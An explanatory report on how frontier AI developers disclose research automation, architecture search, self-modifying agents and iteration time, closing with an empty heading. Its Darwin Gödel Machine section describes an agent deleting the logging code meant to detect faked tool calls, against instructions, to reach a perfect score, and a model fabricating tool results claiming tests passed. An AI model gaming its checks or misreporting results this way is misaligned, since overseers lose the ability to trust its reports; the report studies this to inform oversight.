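# The missing global standard for disclosing automated architecture search, self-modifying components and iteration time in AI development

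## What is missing from AI developers' reports?

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of AI development, from writing code to choosing experiments. It is now routine at the frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, but each describes it differently. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), Anthropic says that its Claude model leads 26% of its model research and development, while Elon Musk said of xAI's Grok models that humans were "gradually getting less and less in the loop". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares how long the company's coding agents (models that can use tools and work through a task largely on their own) run with how many hours its staff work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues,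 2026) cites a general statement from Google that its people use AI in almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas. Nobody outside these companies can convert one of these statements into another. No international rule specifies what developers must disclose about research automation, or in what units.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes an expert workshop, held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in July 2025, whose participants agreed that better data were worth collecting but disagreed about where AI's role in AI research was leading. Some saw the beginning of a feedback loop, in which better AI does more of the research and so produces better AI, faster and faster. Others compared a researcher using a coding agent to a programmer who had moved from machine code to a modern language. John Thickstun,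 a computer scientist at Cornell University, seems closer to the second view, and told ABC News that older models have helped to write the code for newer ones "for years". Toner and colleagues doubt that data alone would settle the disagreement, because each side can explain away evidence against its view.

### From idea to release

A team that wants its next model to read long documents with less computation could have most of the model's layers (the processing steps that text passes through in turn) use only nearby words, and have a few use the whole document. AI systems can propose and rank ideas like this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on standard tests, and in some cases beat human experts.

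The team then designs an experiment, which mostly means writing and debugging code and collecting data. Toner and colleagues judge that AI helps most with this kind of engineering work. One machine learning researcher at their workshop said that, on well-chosen tasks, a model does in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours.

Running an experiment can be as simple as starting the code, but at large scale it means spreading the work over many machines, watching for signs of failure, and often making repairs during the run. OpenAI reports that its researchers' use of agents to monitor runs increased notably between January and August 2026, though Chan and colleagues, writing in March, found only limited data on how well AI does this job. Agents also chart the results and look for patterns across runs. Developers use language models on a very large scale to grade other models' outputs, which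 once required human judges.

Ideas that survive go into the main training run, which can take three months or more. Agents that write code faster don't directly shorten it. The developer then usually uses the finished model inside the company (internal deployment), often before or without releasing it publicly. There, the new model helps with the next round of ideas, code and analysis. Better software can feed back into research almost at once, as Chan and colleagues note in their article on an intelligence explosion, whereas better hardware typically has to wait years for factories. An outsider who counts public releases sees only the last step of this process.

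According to OpenAI, its staff still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, and high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of its agents' output. Sources divide AI development into different steps, so a claim to have automated half of the process would mean something different under each scheme. The March paper by Chan and colleagues has four stages (ideas, experiment design, running and analysis). OpenAI sorts its agents' work into six phases devised by the research group Epoch AI (decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides model building into engineering and research.

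### Search, self-modification and iteration time

An architecture is the design of a model: its layers, how they connect and what each computes. In automated architecture search, software proposes, tests and selects architectures. In the long-document project, a program might generate 200 arrangements of the two kinds of layer, train a small version of each, keep the ten best and derive new variants from those. A person would set the goal and the limits, and the program would pick the design. Information about search therefore helps show whether people or programs design AI models. Toner and colleagues suggest a closely related measure, the ratio of computing used for mainly human-designed experiments to computing used for mainly AI-designed ones, because it could show how far a company's leaders trust the AI agents' research judgment.

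A self-modifying component is a part of an AI system that changes its own weights (the numbers a model learns in training), code, memory or instructions, or helps produce its successor. A coding agent that fails at a task and then adds a line to its own instruction file is a small example, because its later behavior changes without an engineer editing anything. In a larger example, an employee of a frontier developer at the CSET workshop described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new training environments, the simulated tasks on which future models practice. The tools were therefore helping to produce their successors.

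In their March paper, Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. If a change left no record, a reviewer can't understand it or exercise informed control over it.

Iteration time is the elapsed time of one development cycle. Readers can interpret the figure only if they know which cycle it measures. Suppose a team spends 30 days on experiments and then 90 days on a training run, and agents cut the experiments to 15 days. The developer could truthfully announce that its experiment cycle had halved, but the full cycle would have fallen by only one eighth, from 120 days to 105. The speed matters to outsiders because, as Toner and colleagues argue, faster progress leaves researchers, executives and policymakers less time to notice a problem and intervene.

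The measurements that companies have chosen so far capture architecture search, self-modifying components and iteration time only indirectly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, covers how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents and how the company allocates its computing. A search program would be counted in the total for AI-performed research but not shown separately, and none of the three metrics measures time. OpenAI tracks the number of experiments per active experimenter, but this doesn't measure iteration time, because a researcher who runs ten experiments side by side raises the count without shortening any of them. OpenAI also notes that its available computing grew significantly over the same period.

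### What a standard has to fix

Investors can compare two companies' profits because accounting rules set the currency, which subsidiaries to include, which earlier year to compare against, when the accounts are due and who receives them. An outside auditor then examines the accounts. A disclosure standard for AI development would likewise set shared rules for the unit, reporting boundary, baseline, frequency, recipient and checking of developers' reports.

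The comparison with accounting standards is weakest on the unit of measurement, because companies already had money to count in, while research work has no common unit. OpenAI's headline figure for August 2026, 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, measures running time, so it would rise if the agents took longer over the same tasks. Anthropic's 26% is a share of work, so it depends on how the company divides its research into pieces.

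A reporting boundary determines which teams, models, experiments and computing a figure includes. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. If a hypothetical developer has 1,000 researchers by this definition and its agents log 3,000 workdays of running time each day, the ratio is 3 agent-workdays per researcher. If 400 of those researchers are scientists in the narrow sense and account for 2,000 of the agent-workdays, a report restricted to scientists would give a ratio of 5.

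The baseline, the fixed earlier period or method against which a change is measured, can alter a figure's meaning just as much. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, based on an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's engineers were already using AI tools a year earlier, so the doubling is a gain over people with 2025 tools. The gain over people with no AI could be quite different.

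How often a developer reports matters because the numbers can change quickly. Anthropic's share of AI-led research rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. A yearly report with a March cut-off would have shown the 1%, and readers would not have learned of the increase until the following spring.

Some of this information is commercially sensitive, so it also matters who receives it. In the March paper, Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide aggregates. Toner and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the government receives the details and the public receives a more general account. Either plan makes checking more important, because the public cannot examine the confidential figures.

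### No duty, no common definition, no outside check

Developers mostly disclose what they choose to. Toner and colleagues call the releases "patchy" and give three reasons: companies have little incentive to spend money collecting the information, much of it could help a competitor, and some companies may prefer to share what supports the story they tell investors. California and the European Union have adopted transparency rules for frontier AI, but Chan and colleagues, in the intelligence-explosion article, find that the mandatory frameworks either don't adequately cover internal research use or don't specify the indicators.

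Voluntary disclosure has nonetheless grown. On December 4, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published the trend in Anthropic's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. OpenAI had published its own curve the month before. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, remarked that labs rarely share this kind of data. A company that publishes a curve by choice can also stop, and OpenAI argues that it and its competitors should be obliged to track their progress toward self-improving AI in public. However, some workshop participants with government experience praised the informal sharing that already happens between companies and agencies, and Toner and colleagues warn that a strict legal duty could leave more decisions about what to share to the companies' lawyers.

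A duty to disclose would achieve little without common definitions. "Recursive self-improvement", the usual name for AI that improves AI, has no agreed meaning. ABC News found that some leading companies apply it to any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others reserve it for AI that does this fully autonomously. Two developers with identical practices could therefore honestly give a regulator opposite answers about whether they had reached it.

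Outside checks are rare and depend on the developer's invitation. METR's estimate for Anthropic is the most thorough recent example. Chan and Huamani report that the company provided internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview employees. METR takes no payment for such work, though the companies give it access to models and free usage. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published text. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings relied on the redacted material. Readers therefore have the conclusion and a description of what is missing, but must take much of the reasoning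 on trust.

Even so, the check revealed a disagreement that Anthropic's own account would not have shown. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts the company's judgment that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an earlier assessment across four companies, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information on how they used them.

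## What would a report on automated architecture search have to say?

Every automated architecture search has a search space, which is the set of designs the program may consider. In the long-document project described earlier, the space might be every way of choosing between two kinds of layer at each of 24 positions, or about 17 million designs. A proposal method picks candidates from that space, either at random or by learning from earlier results. Training millions of models in full would take too much compute, so the developer uses a smaller test, in this case training a small version of each candidate, to decide which designs to train at full size.

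The total compute is the number of candidates tested times the compute per test, plus the final training. Suppose a team tests 200 candidates at 5 GPU-hours each (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour) and then trains the best one for 50,000 GPU-hours. The search uses 1,000 GPU-hours and the whole project uses 51,000, and a company could publish either number as the compute used for its search.

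Lindauer and Hutter (2019), in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, give a fuller formula for methods that run several searches side by side. If a method runs k searches of length T_search, retests the best design from each for T_valid and trains the final design for T_final, the total time is k · (T_search + T_valid) + T_final. They accept leaving out T_final when the aim is only to identify a good design, and note that this shorter version is by far the more common.

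*Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures* (2026) shows the compute calculation for a real search. The researchers trained 151 new designs, each for about 1 GPU-hour on one task and 20 on another, which makes 151 × (1 + 20) = 3,171 GPU-hours. They state that this total excludes training the designs they started from, retraining for later tasks, and running the language model that wrote the candidates. The language model's compute may not be trivial, because the search called it more than 2,000 times in every round.

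### From fixed menus to written code

In the classical method, people define a set of possible designs and a program searches it. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) used a small neural network, the controller, to generate each design piece by piece. The system trained each design to completion and used its accuracy as a reward to adjust the controller. The search used 800 GPUs for three to four weeks according to one survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), and for 28 days according to another, *AutoML* (2019), which gives a total between 400,000 and 540,000 GPU-hours. Later searches relied more on tests that needed less compute. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), the program trained 20,000 small networks, 450 at a time, and only the best 250 went on to full training.

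Language-model agents can instead write a new design as code, so the search space includes almost anything that runs and respects a few constraints. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents ASI-Arch, which uses this approach to search for better forms of linear attention. Standard attention compares every token (a word or piece of a word) with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, so its computation grows only in proportion to the length.

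An ASI-Arch agent reads summaries of earlier results and some of the roughly 150 notes that the researchers distilled from human papers, then writes a design and its code. Automatic checks reject near-copies and faulty programs. The system trains each remaining design as a 20-million-parameter model on a billion tokens. The design's score gives equal weight to improvement in loss, improvement on benchmarks and another language model's rating of qualities such as novelty and elegance. The system then adds an analysis of the result to a shared record for later rounds.

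ASI-Arch ran 1,773 of these experiments in about 10,000 GPU-hours, or five to six GPU-hours each. That was about half of the project's total of about 20,000 GPU-hours. The researchers retested about 150 designs at 340 million parameters, kept 105, and trained five at 1.3 billion. The best of the five averaged 52.01 across 14 accuracy tests, 0.97 points above DeltaNet, the human-designed baseline. Mamba2, the strongest human-designed competitor, scored 0.34 points above DeltaNet.

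In a speed test on the same hardware, the finalists also processed 18% to 32% fewer training tokens per second than DeltaNet, and they needed more memory. Training each model on the same number of tokens would therefore give the finalists more machine time.

A newer search controls for this by giving every model the same total computation, so designs that need more computation per token train on fewer tokens. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) gave 16 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra different scientific specialties, such as Bayesian filtering and dynamical systems, and had them build on one another's designs. In 80 rounds, the agents produced 63 designs that reached training and evaluation. The researchers scaled the best one up to 1.3 billion parameters, where it beat the human-designed Gated DeltaNet-2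 in every category they tested, by 1.88 points on common-sense reasoning and 0.43 on synthetic retrieval tasks (finding a planted fact in a long text).

The number of candidates in a search means very little unless the size of each test is also reported. ASI-Arch tested 1,773 candidates, 28 times as many as the 63 tested by Liu and colleagues. But Liu and colleagues tested each design at 150 million parameters on roughly 14 billion tokens. Training computation grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so each of their tests used about 100 times as much computation as one of ASI-Arch's, and their whole search used about four times as much. At the other extreme, *Large Discovery Models* (2026) describes an agent loop that made about 255 training runs of five minutes each, or about 21 hours in total.

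### How many designs succeeded?

The number of successes also depends on how success is defined. *LEMUR 2*, a collection of neural networks for research on automated machine learning, includes image-captioning models written by a language model. *LEMUR 2* counts a design as successful if the code passes automatic checks, the model trains for three epochs (full passes through the data) without errors, and validation produces a finite score. By this definition, 357 designs succeeded. A score of zero is finite, so a model could count as a success without producing any usable captions.

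A stricter rule might require a design to beat a human-designed model after the same three epochs. That would reduce the count from 357 to zero, because the best generated model scored 0.1192 on BLEU-4, which measures overlap with reference captions, while the two hand-built baselines scored 0.2336 and 0.3246. The developers acknowledge this shortfall and note that three epochs is a restrictive budget. After 50 epochs, their strongest generated design reached 0.317, slightly below the better baseline's score after three.

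ASI-Arch's success rate is 76% if success means beating DeltaNet in the smaller first test and passing the filters, as 1,350 designs did. It is 6% if the design must also hold up in the larger retest.

Published accounts of this search differ. In March 2026 *ASI-Evolve*, by Xu, Mi and colleagues, presented a broader system from many of the same researchers. Its architecture results have the same 1,773 rounds, 105 designs and five finalists, with identical scores, so this is almost certainly the same search, and a regulator adding up the two papers would count it twice. However, *ASI-Evolve* gives 1,350 as the number of candidates the system generated, while Xu, Liu and colleagues give it as the number that beat DeltaNet. *ASI-Evolve* also reports that the finalists trained on 100 billion tokens, while Xu, Liu and colleagues report 15 billion. It describes the five as representatives of different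 design philosophies, while Xu, Liu and colleagues call them the top five. Both papers are open research with published code, and company summaries would probably be harder to reconcile.

Failed attempts need a counting rule too, because a developer could honestly use "candidates" for any of several different counts. *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026) counts only valid evaluations toward its budget of 250, while Liu and colleagues count rejected proposals toward their 80 rounds. In the search that trained 151 designs, the language model produced about 1,080 acceptable candidates per round, roughly half of what it wrote, and at most 16 of them were trained.

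A test that uses little compute can also exaggerate a gain. During the search by Liu and colleagues, the winning design raised the retrieval score from 28.91% to 50.00%. Under the full evaluation, at the same model size, it rose only from 25.79% to 29.76%. The two scales differ because the search test checked whether the model would continue a given answer correctly, while the full evaluation made it generate the answer. Even so, a report that gave only the search score would lead readers to greatly overestimate the gain.

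### An energy estimate that was 88 times too high

The best-known error about architecture search came from a missing detail about the small-scale test used to compare candidate architectures. "The Evolved Transformer", a 2019 paper from Google, presented a language architecture found by a search program and reported that the search had run for 979 million training steps. It did not report how much energy the search had used, so others had to estimate it.

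In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated the search's energy use and emissions from the training time of a standard full-size model, Transformer (big), which took 84 hours on eight GPUs for 300,000 steps. The search had about 3,263 times as many steps, so it would have taken 274,120 hours on the same eight GPUs. Assuming average data-center overheads and the average American electricity mix, they estimated that it used 656 megawatt-hours and emitted 626,155 pounds (284 metric tons) of carbon dioxide equivalent.

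The estimate used the right number of steps but overstated the computation each one required, because Google's researchers had ranked candidates on a small stand-in task and scaled up only the winners. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson and colleagues (2021) used Google's internal data to report that the search consumed 7.5 megawatt-hours and emitted 3.2 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. The estimate had been 18.7 times too high for an average organization and 88 times too high for Google, whose data centers were more efficient. Patterson and colleagues don't treat the error as carelessness. They say the use of a small task may not have been obvious from the original paper, and they thank Strubell for suggestions on their own paper.

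Press reports then made the error worse by presenting the search's emissions as those of training a single model. A developer usually searches once per type of problem and reuses the result. Google used the Evolved Transformer in a chatbot called Meena, and Patterson and colleagues calculate that this saved 48.5 metric tons of emissions, about 15 times what the search had produced.

*CE-NAS* (2024) repeats the old estimate of 626,155 pounds even though it had been corrected, and describes the 274,120 hours as "GPU hours", although each was an hour on eight GPUs. One line in the original paper about the size of the test model and the energy used would probably have prevented these errors. Correcting the estimate also required access to Google's measurements. Outsiders trying to assess a company's unpublished search would have less information than Strubell and colleagues, who at least had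 a step count.

### What the research checklists ask for

Lindauer and Hutter set out 14 practices for architecture-search papers and turned them into a checklist. They ask researchers to release the code for the search and the training, repeat each search with different random seeds, and report the hardware and computing power used for the entire method. They also ask researchers to count the time spent tuning the search program, because otherwise, they argue, researchers have merely replaced manual design of the model with manual tuning of the search.

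They also ask for two baselines. Random sampling draws one design from the space and keeps it, which shows how good an average design is. Random search draws many, gives each the same test as the method under study, and keeps the best. If a sophisticated method can't beat random search with the same amount of computing, its good results should be credited to the design of the space. Classical methods could fail this comparison. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, found that random search with early stopping did at least as well as ENAS, a leading method of the time. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) concluded that architecture search "by and large does not work" and blamed poor statistical practice for the field's failure to notice.

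Those criticisms predate agents that write code, and the baseline doesn't transfer directly to them, since nobody can draw a uniform random sample from all possible programs. The multi-agent tuning paper offers a substitute for a fixed catalog. In its "random choice" baseline, a language model proposes configurations in separate calls, without the reasoning or debugging stages. Liu and colleagues removed parts of their system one at a time. Without the scientific specialties, the best design's score on their combined measure fell from 1.04 to 0.54, although the agents had the same number of rounds. Either approach would show how much the search procedure contributed beyond the underlying language model.

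Some researchers do use the checklist. *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) answers it point by point, and *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of a thousand papers, recommends attaching it as an appendix. But the pressure to use the checklist comes from publication. Major conferences increasingly expect authors to justify withholding code, which doesn't affect a company that never submits a paper. Lindauer and Hutter acknowledge that industrial labs that depend on proprietary components can find it hard to publish code at all. Their fair comparisons also need a shared dataset, search space and training program, which competing companies are unlikely to have. A checklist attached to a paper covers only the search in that paper, whereas a regulator would also want to know about the searches that a company ran and abandoned. Even for published work, Patterson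 and colleagues saw no way to verify what researchers say about their preliminary experiments.

### Tuning, kernels and human choices

A reporting rule also has to define what counts as architecture search. The hardest case is hyperparameter tuning. Hyperparameters are settings that people or programs fix before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Li and Talwalkar treat architecture search as a special kind of hyperparameter tuning, so there is no natural line between the two. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) distinguishes choosing within a fixed design space from changing the space itself. That distinction suits the paper's subject, agents that rewrite their own code, but it would group classical architecture search with ordinary tuning, since both choose within a fixed space.

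The definition of architecture gives reports a more practical test, which is whether a setting changes the layers, their connections or what they compute. The number of layers is therefore part of the architecture, while the learning rate is part of the training recipe. Many agents change both together, and the recipe can matter more. Lindauer and Hutter cite a result on CIFAR-10, a small image benchmark, where a better recipe added 3% to accuracy and the best choice of architecture added less than 1%. Developers should therefore report mixed searches as architecture search and try to separate the two effects. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) does this by comparing 160 evaluations that tuned only the recipe with 160 that varied both the recipe and the architecture. Pure tuning belongs under a separate heading. So do searches for better training data and learning algorithms, such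 as those Xu, Mi and colleagues ran, which a rule covering only architecture would miss.

A kernel is a low-level program that carries out an operation on a chip. Kernel optimization falls outside architecture search because a better kernel makes the same design run faster without changing what it computes. But kernels can still affect which design a search selects. ASI-Arch stops any training run that is more than twice as slow as the baseline, and Liu and colleagues reject designs that take at least 1.2 times as long per step. A promising design might fail such a limit only because nobody has written a fast kernel for it. The report should state the speed limit and whether the baseline had better-optimized kernels than the candidates.

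A process still counts as automated architecture search if software generated and tested the designs and a researcher then picked from the ranked results, but the report should say who chose at each stage. ASI-Arch would qualify, since its researchers selected the designs for retesting. If a model suggests ten untested ideas and an engineer builds one, that is AI-assisted design, and it belongs in the wider figures on AI research automation.

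### The fields of a report

The share of the final model that came from search is the field most open to interpretation. In the long-document example, the program chose the order of all 24 layers, but people designed both kinds of layer, so reporting "100% of layers" would be true but misleading. Liu and colleagues are more precise. They say that their agents could change how the attention layer stores, updates and reads its memory, while the researchers fixed the model's depth, width and feed-forward network (the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time). A developer could likewise name the components that came from search and state what fraction of the model's parameters they contain. As the Meena case shows, the developer should also name any earlier search whose result it reused.

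ASI-Arch already supplies an entry for most of the fields a report would need.

| Field | What the developer would state | Example: ASI-Arch |
|---|---|---|
| Search space | Parts of the design open to change, and the limits on them | Linear-attention layer, written as code |
| Who set the space | People, software or both, and any material they supplied | Researchers, with about 150 notes from human papers |
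| Candidates | Separate counts for designs proposed, rejected, failed and fully tested | 1,773 experiments |
| Tests | Model size, data and measures at each stage | 20 million parameters on 1 billion tokens, then 340 million, then 1.3 billion |
| Computing | Hardware and GPU-hours per stage, including the proposing model, with final training listed separately | About 10,000 GPU-hours for exploration and 20,000 in all |
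| Selection rule | Score, threshold and who chose at each stage | Loss, benchmarks and a language model's opinion in equal parts; researchers selected designs for retesting |
| Baseline | Best human design under equal computing, plus a random or reduced version of the search | DeltaNet, and a generic search program (OpenEvolve) with the same number of attempts |
| Share of the final model | Components that search chose, their fraction of the parameters, and any earlier search reused | The attention layer in five research models |

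## What is a self-modifying component, and how can its changes be recorded?

Architecture search changes the design of a new model, but usually not the program that does the searching. Self-modification covers four kinds of change, and each leaves different evidence for a reviewer.

### Weights, scaffolds, memory and successors

Some systems keep training while people use them. A bank's fraud detector, for example, might adjust its weights every night to fit that day's transactions. Such changes are hard to review because one update can change millions of weights. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, points out that nobody can break a weight update into named changes, each with its own reason and test. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers, for now, not to let production systems modify their own weights.

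An agent can also edit its scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Developers can keep this software under version control, which stores every past version and shows which lines changed. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse than weight changes.

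Stored memory and instructions are also part of the scaffold, but agents often rewrite them during ordinary work without anyone treating it as a software change. A reporting rule needs a cut-off, or every conversation would count. Ren and colleagues offer a usable one by separating lasting changes from working notes that the system discards when a task ends. They also note that an agent can store the same skill as a tool, an instruction, a memory entry or new weights. A rule that covered only code would therefore miss changes at a company whose agents stored their skills in memory files.

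Finally, a model can supply training data, rewards or code for its successor, as with the thousand training environments that a developer's employee described at the CSET workshop. The older model doesn't change, so a log of its changes would be empty. The effect appears in a different model, perhaps months later and under another name. The successor's record therefore needs a separate lineage field naming every model that helped to make it. There may be several, since one model can write practice tasks while another grades the answers. This field matters because, as *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) notes, an accepted change can also affect successors that inherit its effects.

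### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The best-documented example of an agent that edits its own scaffold comes from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the researchers replaced them with tests. Their system starts from one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The model's weights never change. Each round has four steps:

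1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favors agents with high scores and few working offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent analyzes logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes one improvement and writes it into its code, which produces a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to 200 in total.
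4. The program adds the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. It discards the rest.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included replacing a specific piece of text instead of rewriting a whole file, and making several attempts at a task before choosing the best. The SWE-bench score reached only 39% when the original agent wrote every edit, and 23% without the archive.

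The gains didn't depend on the model. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold scored 19% and the evolved scaffold 59.5%. A company could therefore report that a model's weights hadn't changed while the system built on it scored three times as high. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, roughly twice as much as either comparison run.

According to Li and colleagues, who analyzed the published results, the researchers supplied the first agent, its tools, the benchmarks, the rule for choosing parent agents and the isolated environment in which everything ran. The system could not change the loop that selected and tested its agents.

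### A perfect score from deleting the evidence

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to fix a fault in the underlying model. When the model had a lot of text to keep track of, it sometimes wrote a fake tool call and result, such as reporting that tests had passed when it hadn't run them. To detect this, the researchers had the software log markers whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's text, the model was imitating a tool call.

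One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had deleted the code that logged the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the check detected nothing even though the original fault remained. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating.

A report that gave only scores would have ranked the cheating agent first. The cheating was visible in the text of the edit, so a useful record has to link each test result to the change that produced it, and should also state whether the agent could see or alter the test. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the code was not hidden. In the main experiment, the prompt for diagnosing failures did include the benchmark's private tests. The researchers inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no hard-coded answers.

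### Newer systems

In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, a human-written procedure turned test logs into the instruction for the next improvement. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this procedure editable as well. The researchers ran the new system on two tasks: predicting whether conferences would accept research papers, and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. The score for predicting acceptance rose from 0 to 0.710, but part of that gain came from learning to answer in the required format. The researchers acknowledge that the initial zero didn't reflect the model's real ability.

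The researchers then tested whether the system had become better at making improvements. They froze the improvement procedure and gave the system an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The original procedure produced no gain in 50 rounds, while the evolved one raised the score from 0 to 0.630. A report that covered only task performance would miss this kind of change in the system's ability to improve.

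These agents also wrote their own performance tracker and kept notes on which earlier versions had worked. An auditor might find such notes useful, but the agent can edit them, so they can't replace logs that the developer keeps outside the agent's reach. Zhang and colleagues kept and released such logs, and they warn that self-modifying systems could eventually evolve far faster than people can audit them.

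Self-modifying agents also operate outside the laboratory. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev et al., 2026) describes an agent called Hope that has talked to the public by chat, voice and email since February 2026 while editing its own code. When users noticed that it sometimes sent duplicate messages, the agent found the cause and added a safeguard. Users can suggest changes, but the agent decides which to pursue, and a panel of AI models reviews edits before they take effect.

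An agent like this can also switch to another underlying model by changing its settings. Razzhigaev and colleagues treat that as a change to audit, because a new model may be more capable or refuse fewer requests even though the rest of the system looks the same. An outside provider can cause a similar change by updating a model it hosts, and Akhtyamov acknowledges that a log of scaffold edits does not protect against this. The record therefore has to identify the exact model version in use.

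### Three honest counts of the same changes

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 edits to its scaffold in three months. Tests and reviewers reject 960 of them, and the developer ships the other 40 in a single release. If a regulator asks how many times the system modified itself, the company could honestly answer 1,000 (proposals), 40 (accepted edits) or 1 (release).

The choice between counting proposed edits and counting accepted ones would also affect the trend. If the agent proposed 100 edits in the next quarter and the developer again kept 40, proposals would fall by 90% while accepted edits stayed the same. A low acceptance rate could come from strict tests or from poor proposals, so it is not good or bad in itself.

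Real systems have the same problem. The main run of the Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 new agents, kept about 41 in its archive and yielded one best agent. Razzhigaev and colleagues report 1,522 reviewed self-editing attempts by Hope and 1,085 self-modification commits (changes saved to the code), which suggests that about 71% of attempts succeeded. They also report a "recent" block rate of 63.5%, which suggests that only about 37% did. Both figures could be right, because they may cover different periods and because commits that restore an earlier version skip review, but an outsider can't tell how often a proposed edit is accepted.

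A standard should require developers to report the number of edits proposed, accepted and released over the same period. It should also define an edit, because otherwise an agent that bundles ten changes into one edit would appear to make a tenth as many as an agent that submits each change separately.

### How other regulators handle planned changes

Regulators of medical devices, high-risk AI and cars already have to deal with products that change after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan. The FDA authorizes the planned changes as part of the first marketing application, so the manufacturer doesn't need to submit a new one for them (Ropes & Gray, 2024). A plan has three parts: a description of the modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their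 impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), on August 18, 2025, after an earlier version in December 2024 (National Law Review, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, 2025).

The manufacturer of a program that reads chest X-rays might, for example, plan to retrain it every year on images from new scanners, and to release the update only if it finds at least as many tumors in a fixed test set as the current version does. Such a plan works because the manufacturer can describe the change beforehand. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers knew that it would edit its own code, but not which tools it would rewrite or how. A plan broad enough to cover whatever it might do would allow almost any change to the code.

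A similar assumption underlies the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems that continue to learn. As Akhtyamov explains, a change is not a "substantial modification" if the provider had already decided on it at the initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the law's requirements) and described it in the technical documentation. The term does cover unforeseen changes that affect compliance. For AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, the corresponding obligations apply from December 2, 2027.

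Akhtyamov proposes a way to fit a self-modifying agent into this rule. The provider would fix the set of possible edits and the test for accepting them, and put both in the documentation before deployment. The agent then couldn't learn anything that the permitted edits can't express. In Akhtyamov's simulation, the permitted edits included the correct repair from the start. The proposal seems workable for a bank that wants its software to adapt to a revised rule, but a research agent is useful largely because it can find changes that nobody listed.

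UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates in vehicles, requires the manufacturer to run a certified software update management system, identify each software version, and assess and record whether an update affects any approved system, such as the brakes. If an update fails, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. These requirements don't depend on predicting what future updates will contain.

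The vehicle rules are probably the best of the three models for recording self-modification, because they track what changed. But they assume a manufacturer issues separate updates and has time to assess each one. Hope averaged almost seven commits a day over 161 days. The rules also assume the software being updated has no part in judging the update, whereas a self-modifying agent may both write an edit and influence the tests the edit must pass.

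### What to record

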